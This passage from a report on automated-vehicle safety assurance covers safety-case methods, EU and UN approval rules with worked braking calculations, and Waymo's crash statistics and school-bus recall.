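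Nolte and colleagues suggest analysing the vehicle's behaviour first, without asking how it works inside. Driving too fast past parked cars is dangerous whether a neural network or a fixed rule set the speed. Engineers can then look for causes under whichever standards apply. This approach handles the disagreement about AI well, but the maker still has to decide which harms count. Nolte and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has a complete method for turning safety goals for a vehicle into performance targets for a network.

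### Arguing towards the desired conclusion

The people who write a safety case usually want the product approved. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The official review by Charles Haddon-Cave found that the people who wrote its safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and had treated the case largely as paperwork.

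A tidy diagram can make a weak safety case look convincing. Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues (2025), in *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles*, note that Goal Structuring Notation, a format for diagramming safety arguments, shows how an argument fits together but offers limited help in judging whether the evidence is good enough. Makers also sometimes draw the diagram afterwards to document decisions they have already made.

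Assurance 2.0, developed by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, tries to correct this by making doubts part of the case. Whoever writes the case must look for defeaters, which are reasons why a claim might be false, and either refute each one or openly accept it as a remaining risk. For the sub-claim that the test data represent the street, a defeater might be that the images came from a manually driven van. The maker could refute it by collecting new images from the shuttle, under supervision, and showing that recall stays the same.

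Assurance 2.0 also allows only five kinds of step in an argument: making a vague claim specific, replacing one claim with another, splitting a claim into parts, calculating a result and bringing in evidence. In the shuttle's case, the maker replaces a claim about people on the street with a claim about people in test images. That step is valid only if the images are representative of the street, so the maker has to state this as a side claim and defend it.

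Chen and colleagues, one of whom works for the self-driving software company Wayve, acknowledge that confirmation bias and handling defeaters remain problems in practice. They offer templates that divide development into three phases and check each for six kinds of factor, such as people, methods and measurement. A checklist like this can reveal a forgotten topic, but it can't show that the list of defeaters is complete. People who want their safety case approved may also choose doubts that are easy to refute.

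Independent review is a more direct remedy, provided the reviewers can add their own doubts. Borg and colleagues had engineers inspect their requirements and data specifications in two formal rounds, but all the inspectors came from organisations taking part in the project. For an outside check of the finished case, they relied on academic peer review. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapts AMLAS to systems that learn by trial and error, and has an independent team, rather than the developers, write the plan for the final tests.

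However, AMLAS assumes that the vehicle's safety requirements are correct and leaves their justification to the wider safety case. Independent testers who work only from the detector's requirements would confirm that it finds people 15 metres ahead, but might never consider the child behind the van. The reviewers therefore need access to the hazard analysis and the authority to reopen it.

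## What European and UN rules require of automated vehicles

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* sets out how authorities in the European Union approve the driving systems of driverless vehicles. It lets an approval authority inspect a maker's hazard analysis both when the maker applies for approval and afterwards. It covers three uses: transport within a predefined area, transport along a fixed route between two end points, and automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself. The Hamburg shuttle would fall under the first. Member states keep the right to regulate where and how such vehicles operate, so the shuttle would still need approval for its streets.

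### What counts as unreasonable risk

The maker has to show that the vehicle is free of unreasonable risk. Under the regulation, risk is unreasonable if the overall risk to occupants and other road users is higher than with a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations within the ODD. The right comparison for the shuttle is therefore a minibus with a driver on similar streets in daylight. Averages for all traffic would include motorway and night driving, which the shuttle never does.

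An overall comparison alone would let a maker offset harm to one group against benefits to another. Suppose that, over the same distance, minibuses with drivers seriously injure eight passengers and two pedestrians, while the shuttle seriously injures three passengers and four pedestrians. The total falls from ten to seven, but twice as many pedestrians are hurt. The regulation limits this by requiring the maker to show that risk does not increase overall or in any safety-relevant scenario. The shuttle would meet the overall requirement but fail in the scenario where pedestrians cross the street.

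The maker sets the acceptance criterion, taking into account accident data, the performance of careful human drivers and the state of the art. The only figure for overall risk is in a footnote, which suggests 10⁻⁷ fatalities per hour of operation, based on EU accident data for buses, coaches, trucks and cars. The European Commission calls this figure indicative. A maker may use another metric or method if it can show that the result is still free of unreasonable risk.

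At that rate, twenty shuttles each running 4,000 hours a year would together cause one death in 125 years. Shuttles five times as dangerous would cause one in 25 years, so a small fleet could exceed the criterion for a long time without anyone noticing. The footnote's number also covers only deaths. The definition of unreasonable risk is broader, so a maker that adopts the number still needs a criterion for nonfatal injuries, such as broken bones and head trauma.

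### How the authority assesses a vehicle

The assessment has five parts: traffic scenarios, the safety concept together with the maker's safety management, physical tests, the credibility of simulations, and reporting after release.

The regulation divides scenarios into nominal ones (such as a pedestrian using a crossing), critical ones (such as low sun shining into the camera), and failures of the vehicle's own components. It gives numbers for a minimum set and requires the maker to work out the rest from the ODD. A maker may depart from these numbers if it documents its assumptions, shows that the vehicle is still free of unreasonable risk, and supports this with data from service.

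The safety concept describes the measures that keep the vehicle safe, both when something breaks and when the system misjudges a situation without any fault. The authority makes spot checks, rather than repeating the maker's analysis, to establish whether the safety argument is "understandable and logical", whether the maker has put it into practice and whether the test plans are strong enough. The assessors must know ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, so these standards influence approvals even though the regulation does not require compliance with them. If the authority is satisfied, the remaining risk counts as acceptable for entry into service, but the maker stays responsible for safety throughout the system's life.

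The authority also audits the maker's safety management system, meaning its processes for designing the vehicle, tracking failures, investigating accidents and updating software. A maker that passes receives a certificate valid for at most three years. If the certificate expires or the authority withdraws it, the vehicle may lose its approval too. The audit can establish that a company investigates near misses, but a company with excellent procedures can still build a shuttle that brakes too late.

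In physical tests on a track, the vehicle must avoid a stationary pedestrian dummy, a dummy that crosses at 5 km/h, a cyclist whose path it crosses while turning right, and objects such as a fallen bicycle. Another test checks that it doesn't brake harder than 5 metres per second squared for something it could safely drive over, such as a manhole cover or a small branch. The authority chooses the combinations of speed, target and position, which makes it harder for a maker to tune the vehicle to a known test.

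The regulation does not specify how many times to repeat these collision tests. If the shuttle stopped for the dummy in 30 out of 30 independent runs, the authority could conclude with 95 percent confidence only that it fails in fewer than about 10 percent of such runs. The track tests can therefore expose a bad system, but showing that the accident rate is very low requires other evidence.

Much of that evidence comes from simulation, although approval cannot rest on simulation alone. The maker must compare the simulation with physical tests, estimate the uncertainty in its results and add safety margins where necessary. If the simulated shuttle starts braking a tenth of a second earlier than the real one at 30 km/h, it will stop 0.8 metres sooner. When the simulated shuttle stops half a metre in front of a child, the real one could hit the child. The maker must also document the competence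 of the people who run and validate the simulation, and the authority is not allowed to replace the maker's judgement of their expertise with its own.

After release, the maker must report safety-critical occurrences without delay. These include any collision in which the driving system was engaged and someone needs medical assistance. The maker must report other serious problems, such as driving outside the operational design domain (ODD), within a month. It must also show in an annual report that the vehicle's record is consistent with the safety performance the authority assessed before release.

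The vehicle must record events such as the start of emergency braking, a collision or a system failure, along with the position, the software version and the time to within one second. The mandatory data do not include what the network detected in each image. An investigator could learn that the shuttle began emergency braking at 14:03:07, but not that the network had overlooked the person in the preceding nine images.

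### The cut-in rule

The regulation is most precise about road users who move into the vehicle's path. Its rule uses the time to collision, which is the distance to the other road user divided by the difference in speed. The vehicle must avoid a collision if, at the moment of the cut-in, the time to collision is above

TTC(min) = *v*/(2β) + ρ + τ/2.

Here *v* is the difference in speed, β the vehicle's maximum deceleration, ρ the time it takes to start emergency braking and τ the time the brakes need to reach full force.

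The first term comes from the braking distance. A vehicle decelerating at β needs a distance of *v*²/(2β) to lose a speed of *v*, and at speed *v* it would cover that distance in *v*/(2β) seconds. The delay before braking adds ρ. The brakes then take a time τ to build up evenly to full force, and provide only about half their full braking over that time, which adds τ/2.

For a car with belted passengers, the regulation assumes β = 6 m/s², ρ = 0.1 s and τ = 0.3 s. At 60 km/h, or 16.7 m/s, this gives

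16.7/12 + 0.1 + 0.15 ≈ 1.64 s,

or a gap of about 27 metres. If passengers may be standing or unbelted and another vehicle cuts in, β falls to 2.4 m/s² and τ to 0.12 s. The result is

16.7/4.8 + 0.1 + 0.06 ≈ 3.63 s,

or about 61 metres. If a driver pulls in 40 metres ahead, the car with belted passengers must avoid a collision, but the rule does not require this of a shuttle with standing passengers. The gentler braking protects people who might fall inside the shuttle, at some cost to the people in the other vehicle.

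The European Commission made a different choice for pedestrians and cyclists. The shuttle must be able to brake for them at 6 m/s² even if its passengers are standing. The formula then gives these limits:

| Situation | Speed difference 30 km/h | Speed difference 60 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Belted passengers | 0.94 s (7.9 m) | 1.64 s (27 m) |
| Standing passengers, vehicle cuts in | 1.90 s (16 m) | 3.63 s (61 m) |
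| Standing passengers, pedestrian or cyclist | 0.85 s (7.1 m) | 1.55 s (26 m) |

The example shuttle brakes at only 5 m/s². At 30 km/h, it would need 0.99 seconds to avoid a pedestrian, so it could not meet the 0.85-second limit. Its maker would have to fit better brakes or justify different parameters.

A cut-in by a vehicle or cyclist begins when it is more than 30 centimetres into the lane. The rule applies only if the road user was visible for at least 0.72 seconds before that point. It applies in all weather, although ordinary tyres cannot brake at 6 m/s² on packed snow. To comply strictly, a maker would have to exclude snow from the ODD.

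The rule also limits how many images in a row the network can miss a cyclist in, although it doesn't mention images or networks. At the shuttle's ten images a second, 0.72 seconds of visibility plus 0.1 seconds to start braking amounts to about eight images. In the tightest case, a network that missed a cyclist in the first nine images would cause a failure, whatever its average recall.

When the shuttle itself turns into or across traffic, the regulation makes more allowance for the other driver. The shuttle must choose a gap large enough that a driver with right of way, assumed to take 1.5 seconds to react, does not have to brake harder than 3 m/s².

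### Pedestrians and cyclists who cross

On urban and rural roads, an automated vehicle travelling at up to 60 km/h must avoid hitting an unobstructed pedestrian crossing at up to 5 km/h or an unobstructed cyclist crossing at up to 15 km/h. Most adults walk across at 5 km/h or less, but a child chasing a ball easily exceeds that. If someone crosses faster than these limits and the vehicle can no longer avoid a collision, it may instead reduce the severity of the impact, provided the maker can show that this makes people safer.

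When someone steps out from behind an obstacle, the vehicle must slow by at least 20 km/h before impact. In the example of the child who appears 5 metres in front of the shuttle, a shuttle travelling at 30 km/h that reacted instantly still hit the child at about 16 km/h. It slowed by only 14 km/h, so it would fail. If it braked at 6 m/s², it would hit the child at 11 km/h, and the reduction of 19 km/h would fall just short. A shuttle travelling at 20 km/h would stop in time, so in this case the rule gives the maker a good reason to slow the shuttle beside parked cars.

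The same rule is weak for faster vehicles. A car travelling at 50 km/h could hit the child at 30 km/h and still meet the required reduction. The regulation also does not specify how far ahead the hidden person appears, though authorities may take guidance from the test scenarios of Euro NCAP, the European consumer crash-test programme. Under a separate requirement, makers must ensure anticipatory behaviour around pedestrians and cyclists, including hidden ones, but no speed or distance is specified. An authority that relied only on the 20 km/h figure could approve a vehicle that passes parked vans much too fast.

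### Valet parking and the limit on numbers

Since 2022, EU law has allowed driverless vehicles only in small series, with at most 1,500 registrations of each type per year. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), adopted on 3 March 2026, is a step towards lifting that limit for automated valet parking. The Commission considers the technology ready for large-scale production, but wanted additional safety requirements before allowing unlimited numbers. The limit still applies to shuttles and robotaxis.

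The new requirements set a maximum speed of 30 km/h. They also replace the time-to-collision limits with a stricter rule that a car parking itself must avoid every collision with a road user or obstacle in its direction of travel. The tests include people who emerge from behind something, so a car in a crowded garage will often have to drive far below 30 km/h to comply.

Several tests deal directly with perception. The tester covers a sensor while the car is moving, cuts its data connection, or places objects in its path that are hard to detect because they reflect light or barely stand out from the background. The tester also uses the "smallest relevant object", the smallest vulnerable road user the system can detect and react to. The maker specifies this object, and the approval authority sets the pass and fail criteria.

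The definition is somewhat circular. A maker that chose a standing child as the smallest relevant object could pass those tests with a car that fails to detect a toddler sitting on the ground. The duty to avoid all collisions would still cover the toddler, and the authority can request further tests, but only if someone there thinks of this case.

### The UN rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026, countries in the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a body of the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), approved rules for automated driving that, unlike the EU's, are meant to work worldwide. The rules are set out in two documents with matching technical requirements. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 comes under a 1998 agreement that also includes countries where manufacturers certify their own vehicles, such as the United States. UN Regulation No. 185 comes under a 1958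 agreement whose members recognise each other's approvals.

Both documents rest on the same five elements, which Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes from the draft that experts approved in January:

- The maker must run a safety management system from development to the period after release, with periodic independent audits from inside and outside the company.
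- It must submit a safety case showing that the driving system is free from unreasonable risk.
- It must test the system in simulation, on a track and in real traffic, and show that the simulations are credible.
- It must monitor vehicles in service, investigate safety-relevant events and report them to the authorities.
- The vehicle must record safety-related data in a standard format and protect them from manipulation.

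A few requirements concern the driving itself. The system must detect and respond to relevant objects and events, its behaviour "shall not cause a collision", and it must aim to reduce the severity of collisions it cannot avoid. Sidley notes that the draft set no objective, quantitative performance requirements and mandated no particular technology. According to the session report in UNECE's *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026), a representative of Japan, which co-chaired the drafting group, acknowledged that the drafts rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict test methods with pass and fail criteria.

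The UN and EU rules also set different benchmarks. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reports that automated driving must match or exceed the performance of a competent human driver, while the EU definition compares the vehicle with manual driving in a comparable service. Accident data for manual driving include crashes caused by drunk, tired and distracted people, so a shuttle could improve on that record and still drive worse than a careful driver. The UN benchmark is therefore more demanding in principle, but harder to measure, because nobody keeps separate accident statistics for careful drivers.

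### Where the UN rules apply

UN Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified the members of the 1958 agreement of the draft on 30 July 2026. Unless more than one-fifth of them object within six months, it will count as adopted and enter into force at the end of January 2027. A country that objects, or gives notice that it does not intend to apply the regulation from that date, will not have to apply it. UN News reported in June that the new rules should take effect in about a month, which does not match this timetable.

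Establishing the technical regulation did not change any country's law. Twelve parties to the 1998 agreement, among them China, the EU, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, established it by consensus on 24 June, and Albania, Azerbaijan and Tunisia abstained, according to UNECE's *ADS* (2026). NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each party is expected to start its own process for adopting all or part of the text. A party that decides it cannot do so gives the World Forum its reason in writing.

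According to Sidley, the United States will almost certainly not copy the text into its regulations, because federal vehicle standards have to be specific and objective. The technical regulation may still influence what American regulators consider good evidence. China told the other countries in January that its national rules build on the draft and add more detailed provisions. A maker could therefore face different requirements in two countries that voted for the same text.

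### No required score for the network

Neither the EU nor the UN rules set a minimum accuracy for the network that detects people, or a range of perturbations under which its output must stay the same. The EU regulation requires makers to demonstrate "adequate robustness" of perception against sensor faults and bad weather, but does not quantify it. It mentions detection rates only as one way to compare a simulation with reality.

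| | EU Regulation 2022/1426 | UN technical regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Manual driving in a comparable service | Competent and careful human driver |
| Figure for overall risk | 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour, indicative | None |
| Figures for particular manoeuvres | Yes, including cut-ins and crossings | None |
| Minimum recall of the network | None | None |
| Required stability of the network | None | None |

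The rules contain little about AI in general. The EU regulation has one sentence on learning, which requires a maker to document how its algorithms process data if they continue to learn. The March 2026 amendment did not add to this. A later amendment could add something closer to Article 15 of the AI Act, which the Commission must now take into account.

Experts at the UN discussed AI separately. In 2024 they proposed a resolution with guidance on AI in road vehicles, but retitled it a "guidance document" because of its level of maturity, according to UNECE. Canada and the European Commission saw value in it but felt that the World Forum did not need to endorse it yet. The draft technical regulation contained a statement on the use of AI, which the industry associations for suppliers and carmakers sought to clarify in December 2025 (CLEPA and OICA's *ADS* (2025)).

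Countries are also preparing guidance on interpreting the new rules. UNECE describes a draft that sets each requirement beside an explanation and examples. Its topics include the ODD, behaviour in critical situations, simulation, the safety case and monitoring, but there is no separate topic for AI or trained networks. An authority that wants to know how many pedestrians the shuttle's network may miss would have to look in the maker's safety case.

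### Technology-neutral or vague

Supporters regard the absence of such scores as an advantage. Khastgir (2026), in *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN*, praises the rules as technology-neutral and independent of any particular use. According to UNECE, OICA and CLEPA told the World Forum that the safety-case approach ensures a high level of safety and leaves room for innovation. Both associations represent companies that will have to comply and would benefit from that room, but the argument has merit. Suppose one shuttle relies on cameras alone and another also has lidar, which measures distances with laser light. The second might avoid more collisions even if its camera network has lower recall, so a minimum recall for camera networks could exclude the safer vehicle.

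The sharpest complaints about vagueness also come from industry. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers, suppliers and developers of automated vehicles in the United States, supported the technical regulation but sent NHTSA a long list of objections to the draft. It argued that the comparison with a competent and careful driver cannot be measured objectively, because researchers have not yet agreed on how such a driver performs. It also objected that the draft set no benchmark for "sufficient" validation, so a maker could not know when it had tested enough.

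The Alliance for Automotive Innovation also objected to the rule that the system must not cause collisions. It considers this impossible to guarantee, given blocked sensors, unpredictable people and the physics of braking, and would prefer a requirement based on unreasonable risk. That would avoid an absolute duty, but it would not make the rules more measurable unless somebody also specified how much risk is unreasonable.

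The association also found parts of the draft too detailed, especially the simulation rules, which extend to the qualifications of individual employees. The two complaints are compatible because the draft was specific about how a company should work but not about how well its vehicle must drive. American law favours the opposite approach, and the association argues that rules about processes do not establish a minimum level of safety.

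The association's complaint about incident reports is less convincing. The draft used "medical attention" as a threshold, which the association warns could include getting a bandage at a pharmacy. But a small fleet will rarely kill or seriously injure anyone, even if it is fairly dangerous. If a shuttle knocks over and bruises three people at the same crossing, the authority needs to know before someone is hurt more seriously.

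Vague requirements are a problem under the 1958 agreement because if one country's authority accepts a weak safety case, other countries that apply the regulation are supposed to recognise the approval. UNECE reports that during the drafting, Switzerland asked whether the requirements for an authority's competence also apply to authorities that receive an approval from abroad, and the United Kingdom replied that they apply only to the authority that grants it. A maker could therefore look for the most lenient competent authority. The planned guidance is meant to harmonise decisions, but examples of good evidence do not set a limit that every authority has to enforce. UNECE's *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026) scheduled a refined version of the guidance for September 2026.

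Rules can sometimes be both technology-neutral and precise. The EU's cut-in formula specifies to a hundredth of a second when a vehicle must avoid a collision, and it applies equally to vehicles that use cameras, lidar, neural networks or conventional software. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation asks for objective, scenario-based measures of this kind. They would give authorities a common minimum, but the safety case would still be needed because nobody can write a formula for every situation on a street. For now, the UN rules leave that minimum to each authority's judgement, and the trade journalist Holzer calls their requirements for driving skills "manageable" in *UN Adopts Regulations for Automated Vehicles*.

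The drafting group has three more years to improve the text. It plans at least two rounds of amendments to both documents, with final proposals due by January 2029, according to the regulatory database GlobalAutoRegs. By then, vehicles approved under the first version may have been on the road for two years.

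## The case for judging systems by their record on the road

A safety case is in effect a forecast of how often a vehicle will hurt people. Once enough vehicles are in traffic, anyone with the data can count the injuries and compare them with those that human drivers cause over the same distance. People who favour this approach regard recall, stability proofs and track tests as stand-ins for the injury count. They also warn that extra years of testing do harm, because human drivers go on killing people in the meantime.

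### The cost of waiting

*The Enemy of Good*, a 2017 study by the American research institute RAND, models road deaths under two policies. One allows driverless vehicles once they are 10 percent safer than the average human driver, and the other waits until they are 75 or 90 percent safer. According to Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save "hundreds of thousands" of lives*, the early policy saved more lives in nearly all the short-term scenarios and in every long-term one, possibly hundreds of thousands more over 30 years. This is partly because the technology improves faster once it is on the road, as RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) emphasises.

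Whether releasing driverless vehicles early saves lives depends on how it affects the arrival of safer ones, as a simplified example shows. Suppose human drivers would cause 1,000 deaths a year on trips that driverless vehicles could take over. Vehicles that are 10 percent safer would save 100 lives a year, and vehicles that are 90 percent safer would save 900. If the safer vehicles arrive in ten years either way, releasing the first ones now saves 1,000 lives. If experience on the road brings the safer ones forward by two years, the total rises to 2,600. But if early crashes cause a backlash that delays the safer ones by two years, early release results in 600 more deaths overall.

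The argument also depends on knowing that the first vehicles are 10 percent safer. Deaths are too rare for test drives to establish this. If the vehicles were 10 percent more dangerous instead, the early policy would cause 100 more deaths a year until someone noticed.

### Release first, investigate afterwards

US federal law comes closest to this approach. Because makers certify their own vehicles and need no federal approval for the driving system, NHTSA relies largely on how the vehicles perform in traffic. Companies must report any contact that causes, or allegedly causes, damage, injury or death. If the reports suggest a defect, NHTSA can open a preliminary evaluation, which may lead to a recall. If the agency later doubts that the repair worked, it can open a recall query.

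Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, owns its driverless cars, so it can carry out a recall by updating their software and can restrict where they drive until a repair is ready. After cars drove into standing water on faster roads, Waymo tightened its weather limits and updated its maps by 20 April 2026, while it was still working on the final remedy, according to NHTSA. It restricted freeway driving when cars entered closed construction zones, according to another NHTSA recall notice. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 30 November 2026) reported two further recalls covering all 4,488 vehicles, after cars had entered closed freeway lanes and had failed to stay stopped for police hand signals.

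The federal review of vehicles without ordinary controls is a partial exception. Techdirt reported in September 2026 that NHTSA was investigating Tesla for deploying its Cybercab in Austin without seeking the kind of exemption Zoox had obtained. The review may also shrink, because the government has proposed dropping the brake-pedal requirement for cars with higher levels of automation, according to Law360's *NHTSA Floats Rule Nixing Brake Pedals In Autonomous Vehicles*.

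In California, a company needs a license from the Department of Motor Vehicles before it can deploy driverless vehicles. The department licensed Waymo in September 2021. About 55 percent of Waymo's driverless miles come from Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area. A good record there is evidence of the vehicles' safety, but it can't show that self-certification alone would have kept unsafe vehicles off the road.

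### What 271 million miles show

By June 2026 Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles (437 million kilometres) without a human driver, in California, Phoenix, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares their crashes on surface streets with a human benchmark, using methods that its researchers published in the peer-reviewed journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*:

1. They count crashes reported to NHTSA in which anyone suffered an injury, inside or outside the car and whoever was at fault.
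2. They calculate a human crash rate from police records and mileage data for passenger vehicles in the same counties, leaving out freeways.
3. They raise the human injury rate to allow for the 32 percent of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police.
4. They give more weight to the areas where Waymo drives most, because denser areas generally have higher crash rates.

The researchers count crashed vehicles rather than crashes. If two human drivers each travel 100 miles and then collide, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver crashed after 100. A robotaxi that crashes after 100 miles has done no worse than either of them, yet it would look twice as dangerous if compared with a rate of one crash per 200 miles.

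| Crashes | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Pedestrian, any injury | 93 | 7 | 93% | 84–97% |
| Cyclist, any injury | 65 | 9 | 86% | 74–94% |
| Motorcyclist, any injury | 43 | 8 | 82% | 63–92% |

The counts in the first two rows come from Waymo's published rates and differences. Waymo shows its own confidence intervals in charts. The intervals here come from a Poisson calculation on the counts, and they are slightly too narrow because the calculation treats the human figure as exact. Even at the cautious end of the interval, motorcyclists suffer 63 percent fewer injury crashes, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. The result has also held as Waymo's cars have driven more miles. The peer-reviewed comparison at 56.7 million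 miles found 92 percent fewer pedestrian crashes and 82 percent fewer crashes with cyclists and motorcyclists, according to eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good*.

Almost half of the remaining injury crashes, 88 of them, are front-to-rear collisions, where the reduction is only 48 percent. Because Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault, these include any in which a car hit a Waymo that had braked for an object that wasn't there.

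The record does not yet show whether Waymo's cars cause fewer deaths. Waymo says it has too few miles to detect a statistically significant difference, and it doesn't report deaths separately. The category "serious injury or worse" includes deaths, but a drop there could come mostly from injuries that people survive. The comparison also leaves out freeways, where crashes happen at higher speeds.

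As indirect evidence, Waymo simulated its system in reconstructions of fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona. The system avoided every crash when simulated as the driver who initiated the crash, and 82 percent when simulated as the other driver. But simulation is one of the proxies that the road record was supposed to replace. The best record available cannot yet confirm RAND's argument, because that argument is about deaths.

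### Does the benchmark match?

The size of the improvement depends heavily on the human drivers in the comparison. Waymo's injury crash rates are similar in San Francisco and Los Angeles, at 0.67 and 0.86 per million miles, but the human benchmark is 6.71 in San Francisco and 2.49 in Los Angeles. The reduction is therefore 90 percent in San Francisco and 65 percent in Los Angeles, mainly because the human rates differ.

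An error in the benchmark could change the percentages considerably without changing the conclusion. Across all five areas, the human injury rate is 5.6 times Waymo's. Even if people reported every injury crash to the police, and the benchmark needed no correction for unreported ones, the reduction would still be about 74 percent. Waymo cannot adjust the benchmark for the time of day, and crash rates tend to be higher late at night, but the missing adjustment would have to inflate the human rate more than fivefold to explain the whole result.

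Waymo's cars also have no driver who could get hurt, and they sometimes travel empty, which must account for part of the reduction in injuries. But it cannot explain the 82 percent reduction in crashes in which any vehicle's airbag deployed, since Waymo's airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside.

The serious-injury figure is more sensitive to small changes in the count. Waymo includes a crash in that category only once a police report confirms the severity, and marks the others as unknown. The category has only three crashes, so late reports confirming two more would lower the reduction from 95 to 91 percent, which would still be a large improvement.

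A stricter objection is that an automated driver should do better than an average that includes drunk drivers and old cars. Insurance data partly address this. A study by the reinsurer Swiss Re with Waymo covered 25 million miles driven by Waymo's cars. They had 92 percent fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers overall and 90 percent fewer than drivers of cars from model years 2018 to 2021, so the age of the cars explains little of the difference.

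The EU's and the UN's benchmarks are both hard to apply to this record. The comparable service under the EU's benchmark would be a taxi, but Waymo says there are no public data on crashes and mileage for taxis or human ride-hailing. There is also no crash rate for the UN's competent driver, although Waymo compares its system with a sober, attentive driver when it tests collision avoidance.

### Whose record, and at whose risk

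One company's record is not evidence about another's software. In June 2026, two senators asked NHTSA to examine the crash statistics Tesla publishes for its "Full Self-Driving" system, according to Claims Journal's *Senators Ask for Review of Tesla's 'Full Self-Driving' Safety Data* (2026). If each company chose its own definition of a crash and its own benchmark, buyers and authorities could not rank the companies. Outsiders can check Waymo's calculations because it publishes the report numbers and mileage needed to repeat them.

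Applying the results to another city is less speculative, but still uncertain. Waymo argues that each good result builds confidence in its process for approving vehicles, and therefore in its future results elsewhere. The reductions in five areas support this, but all five are American and none gets much snow. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) also point out that the cars drive only on urban roads that the company has mapped in advance. Moia's shuttles in Hamburg use different software on different streets, so the German authority could adopt Waymo's method but could not rely on its numbers.

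A new maker has no record, and people on the street bear the risk while it acquires one. How long this takes depends on the size of the fleet. Suppose a maker's vehicles had injury crashes twice as often as the human drivers in Waymo's benchmark, who have 3.77 per million miles. After 1.3 million miles, the vehicles would have had about ten injury crashes, compared with about five for the human drivers. Human drivers would have ten or more over that distance only 3 percent of the time, so an authority would have good grounds to step in. A fleet that drove two million miles a week, which was Waymo's pace in October 2025 according to NHTSA, would cover that distance within a week. Ten shuttles running 4,000 hours a year at an average of 15 km/h would need about three and a half years.

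The usual reply is to start with a small fleet and expand as the evidence improves. This limits the number of people at risk at any time, but it slows the discovery of a bad system. Starting small works best if the maker has good reasons, before the first trip, to expect the system to drive safely. Waymo itself takes this position, using a safety case to decide whether a system is ready and the crash record to check that decision afterwards.

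The record omits some harms. Waymo counts only crashes in which another road user or object touches its car, so if a driver swerved around a stopped robotaxi and hit a cyclist, the crash would not appear. The benchmark for human drivers leaves out such crashes too. A delayed ambulance would also not appear in the record. Law360's *NHTSA Says AVs Must Stop Interfering With First Responders* reported that the government urged developers to fix vehicles that get in the way of police, fire trucks and ambulances.

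### The school-bus recall

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that is picking up or dropping off children. Waymo's cars had a feature that kept them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. In August 2025 Waymo changed how its software predicts what other road users will do, and by mid-September most of the fleet had the new version. The software could now classify a car that had correctly stopped for a school bus as blocking it, and the car would then drive on while the bus's red lights were still flashing.

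Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) dates the first known case to 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then passed its extended stop arm. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October after an incident in Georgia, and thought earlier incidents were likely given how far the fleet was driving. Waymo's engineers found the cause that month. On 30 October a company committee decided not to wait for the next regular software release. Waymo installed a correction in every affected car between 5 and 17 November, finishing eight weeks after the first known case.

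The school district in Austin, Texas, did not consider the problem solved. The Robot Report found that the district's lawyer had listed 19 illegal passes of school buses, including one while a student was still in the road. Five happened after Waymo assured the district that software updates would fix the problem. The district asked Waymo to stop driving when children were travelling to and from school, and on 24 November an NHTSA official asked the company whether it would (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo refused because it believed the fixes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). The company filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles on 10 December, more than three weeks after it finished installing the remedy.

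On 12 January 2026 another Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether the bus had active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. The NTSB, the federal accident investigation board, gives this preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Five human drivers passed the same bus. The software was right to stop the car and send the query, so a test of the car alone might have missed the failure.

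In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Most of the incidents it had identified came after Waymo said it had completed the remedy, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). More than a year after the first case, the regulator has still not established whether the remedy was adequate, which the query will assess along with the cause of the later incidents. Waymo says it has received no school-bus citations since March, according to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026).

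According to Waymo's recall report, none of the passes it covers led to a collision, so a regulator that looked only at injuries would have had no reason to act until a car hit a child. Video, police citations and the school district's complaints revealed the problem. A track test with a stationary school bus might have caught the fault before release, but only if the tester had kept the bus there long enough for the car to stop waiting and drive past.

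### What Congress would add

Several proposals would require evidence before release. The *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (U.S. Congress, 2026), which Representative Bob Latta introduced in February, would ban the sale of an automated driving system unless its maker had written a safety case. The case would have to include the hazard analyses, the maker's acceptance criteria and an explanation of how the system responds to pedestrians, emergency vehicles and school buses. NHTSA would have to issue a matching safety standard by 30 September 2027. Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles* says the bill could become the first federal statute devoted to the safety of autonomous vehicles.

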